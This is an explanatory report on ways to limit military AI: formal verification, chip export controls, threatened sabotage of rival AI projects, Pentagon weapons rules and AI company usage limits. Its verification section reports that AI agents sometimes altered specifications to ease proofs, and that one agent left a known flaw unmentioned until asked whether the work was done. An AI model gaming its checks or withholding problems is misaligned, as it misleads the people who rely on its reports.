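The two researchers' time was probably the largest cost, since they designed the overall approach and typed 6,058 prompts. If both had worked every day at $1,000 a day, the total would be about $31 per line. This is only roughly comparable with the figure for seL4, which includes designing and writing the kernel. The seL4 proofs also show that one program cannot learn another's secrets, which the xv6 proof does not cover.

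Agents also make proofs easier to maintain. Any change to a program can break its proof, but the agents typically repaired the xv6 proof in 35 minutes, and the slowest repair took about 12 hours. By comparison, DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says that testing a software upgrade for an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months.

The main objection is that a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and the specification may be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an AI-written encryption program that passed every proof even though part of it was wrong for every version of the method except the smallest. The specification contained the same mistake, and only a test with known answers exposed it. In the xv6 project, agents sometimes changed a specification to make it easier to prove. Near the end, the researchers found that their crash recovery guarantee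 was empty because it assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document but mentioned it only when the researchers asked whether the work was finished.

*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) applies the objection to a system's design. If the Little Bird's designers had mistakenly allowed the camera to command the flight computer, a proof would have confirmed that the camera could do so. The article's partial answer is that writing a specification makes designers state early which parts they trust. Ruling out a whole category of flaw also means they no longer have to decide which examples of it to patch first.

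Coverage is growing slowly. In August 2026 Proofcraft, a company that maintains seL4's proofs, completed the kernel's main security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors with support from Britain's NCSC (Proofcraft, 2026). DARPA is testing its tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone, in a project that began in 2025 and should last about two years. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) cites a DARPA estimate that wide use of such methods could remove 80 to 90% of the American armed forces' cyber vulnerabilities. DARPA paid for many of the tools, so it has an incentive to be optimistic. The paper describes the successes so far as small-scale.

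If the estimate is right, the effect would be large. In the earlier model with 100 flaws, when both sides find 90% of the flaws and defenders install half the patches in time, an attacker has about 50 usable flaws. Removing 85 of the 100 beforehand would leave the attacker with about seven usable flaws, and a more intelligent search could not find the ones that had been removed.

Formal verification would not stop attackers from stealing passwords, bribing insiders or jamming signals. They could also try to fool image-recognition software, which is difficult to verify because nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of pixels show a tank. Formal verification therefore redirects the trend more than it slows it. The protected machine needs less intelligence to defend itself, but its makers have a reason to want more capable agents to write the proofs.

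### Restricting chips

The sanctions on Russia are a practical test of whether export controls can keep AI out of weapons. Bondar counted 705 AI-related parts from Russian drones in a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts from Russian weapons. These were 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors, and more than half of the 705 came from companies headquartered in the United States.

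These figures show that American parts still reach Russia, but not that the companies sold them there. Distributors in other countries can resell ordinary electronics many times. The figures also do not show how many drones Russia would have built without sanctions, which may have raised prices or caused delays.

Small computers are easy to smuggle. Russia reportedly launched 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in one month. If each had carried a 100-gram computer, a year's supply at that rate would weigh about 2.6 tonnes and fit in a lorry. A higher price might matter more. The Molniya's initial price was around $300, so a computer costing a few hundred dollars would already roughly double the cost of the drone.

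Controls are more likely to limit general models, which take thousands of powerful chips to train. Russia plans to increase its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion operations a second) by 2030. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of that planned capacity for more than three years. Russian developers have instead adapted foreign models and put small recognition programs into drones, so a shortage of computing power seems to favour narrow skills over general intelligence.

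Recent American controls focus on large-scale computing. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from advanced American chips abroad instead of importing the chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely.

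China proposed its own controls on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already published in open-source releases or papers, and does not cover access through websites or apps. The proposal would therefore do little about the Qwen and DeepSeek models that Russian developers and cyber attackers have already downloaded.

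Critics argue that export controls encourage a rival to make its own chips and to find training methods that need fewer of them, which would weaken the controls over time. Supporters can reply that a chip industry takes many years to build, and that a delay is useful if governments use it to improve their defences or negotiate. On the evidence so far, export controls can slow the development of general models, but they have not kept narrow machine intelligence out of drones.

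In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed tracking advanced chips after sale, partly through built-in software that reports their location. This might work for the expensive chips in data centres, but is unlikely to work for the small processors used in cameras, robots and drones. They mainly wanted to keep advanced chips from terrorists and other rogue actors, and proposed using a threat to restrain rival great powers.

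### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (who founded the data company Scale AI) call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that no country will start a nuclear war if its enemy can destroy it in return. If one state tried to gain complete dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's computers or, in the extreme case, bomb the building. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is relatively easy and that the great powers already deter each other in this way.

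The evidence that threatening preventive sabotage works is mostly historical analogy. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the example is better evidence that states consider preventive sabotage than that the threat of it works.

The threat must also be very reliable if the prize is large. A state that values success at four times what it would lose if sabotage ruined the project will stop only if it expects sabotage to succeed more than 80% of the time. If its rival has a 90% chance of noticing the project and an 80% chance of then wrecking it, the combined chance is 72%, so the state carries on.

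Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism of superintelligence deterrence, in the 2025 article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* for the online magazine AI Frontiers, was that detection is difficult. A rival can see a large data centre from space, but cannot tell whether the computers inside are training a customer-service program or a superintelligence. False alarms are another danger. If a country runs 20 harmless large projects a year and a foreign intelligence service correctly clears 95% of them, the service will wrongly identify one a year as a bid for dominance.

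A false alarm could start a war. In a RAND commentary published soon after the proposal, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence and worried about escalation. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can recognise, whereas under the proposal a state would attack first, over something its rival might do later. The rival might treat the bombing of a data centre like the bombing of any other valuable site.

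Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these problems and recommended that states make clear in advance how they would respond at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. The last measure would help most with false alarms but, like treaty inspections, could expose secrets. Covert sabotage would carry less risk of war than bombing, though it would be a less obvious warning to others.

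If the threat of sabotage worked, it could slow or stop an open attempt to build a superintelligence first, but it would not stop states from building better drones. Hendrycks and colleagues describe adopting AI-enabled weapons as increasingly essential to military strength, and list preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres among the simpler technical tasks. To make the threat credible, a state would need agents good enough to break into some of the world's best-defended networks, and its rivals would need better defences against them. Sabotage as a deterrent might therefore hold back the most general AI while increasing demand for more intelligent cyber weapons.

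### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

A government can also restrain its own forces. The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It allows weapons that choose their own targets but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before forces receive them. Certain defensive systems that an operator supervises are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

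The directive also requires tests to show how a weapon performs in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This could encourage more intelligent designs, because a fixed seeker that any decoy can fool should fail such a test. But the directive requires new tests when a weapon changes substantially, including through machine learning, which discourages weapons that keep learning in the field. If new tests took a month and the enemy changed tactics every two weeks, the approved version would always be out of date. The rule therefore favours weapons whose makers do the learning between missions, as Ukrainian companies already do.

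The wording of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was still in dispute in 2026, and people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the definitions needed only an update. The definitions determine which weapons need a review, so a small change could exempt a whole class of drones.

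Other decisions that year were aimed at speed. In his January strategy, Pete Hegseth had already listed testing among the barriers to adopting AI. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that he had ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems, reporting directly to the top of the department. At the end of September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later its planners issued a memo with near-term deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The planners aim for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. None of this repeals the directive, but officials who review weapons will be under more pressure to approve them quickly.

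Much of the testing that such rules require protects the army that does it, because a weapon that attacks friendly vehicles, or that soldiers refuse to switch on, is of little use however soon it arrives. The usual objection is that the rules bind only the side that adopts them, so an army that spends a year testing a drone may face an enemy that tested a similar one in combat the previous week. The rules may delay some weapons and limit their freedom to act, but an army can still improve perception, navigation and planning.

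### Limits that AI companies set

Companies can refuse to let armed forces use their models in certain ways. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It considered current AI too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

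In response, President Donald Trump told federal agencies in late February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally used for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and the Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

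Anthropic's limits also did not stop American forces from using Claude to generate and rank targets in Iran, because people still made the final decision to attack. Like the Pentagon's directive, the company's limit on weapons restricted autonomy but left the military free to use more intelligent software.

The main weakness of such limits is that suppliers are easy to replace. If one company's model is three months ahead of its competitors' and the company refuses a contract, the army loses about three months of progress, plus the time it needs to switch. The delay would be longer if every leading company refused, but each has a commercial reason to accept the work that another turns down. An army can also use open models, which no supplier can withdraw.

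Companies have more influence when they are well ahead or when they act together. Anthropic let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before the public could, which gave them time to patch flaws even though other companies would eventually build similar models. A company's refusal to allow a particular use can also draw public attention to it, and legislators might then pass a law restricting that use for all suppliers. Without such a law, a government that objects to one company's conditions can usually buy a slightly less capable model from another.
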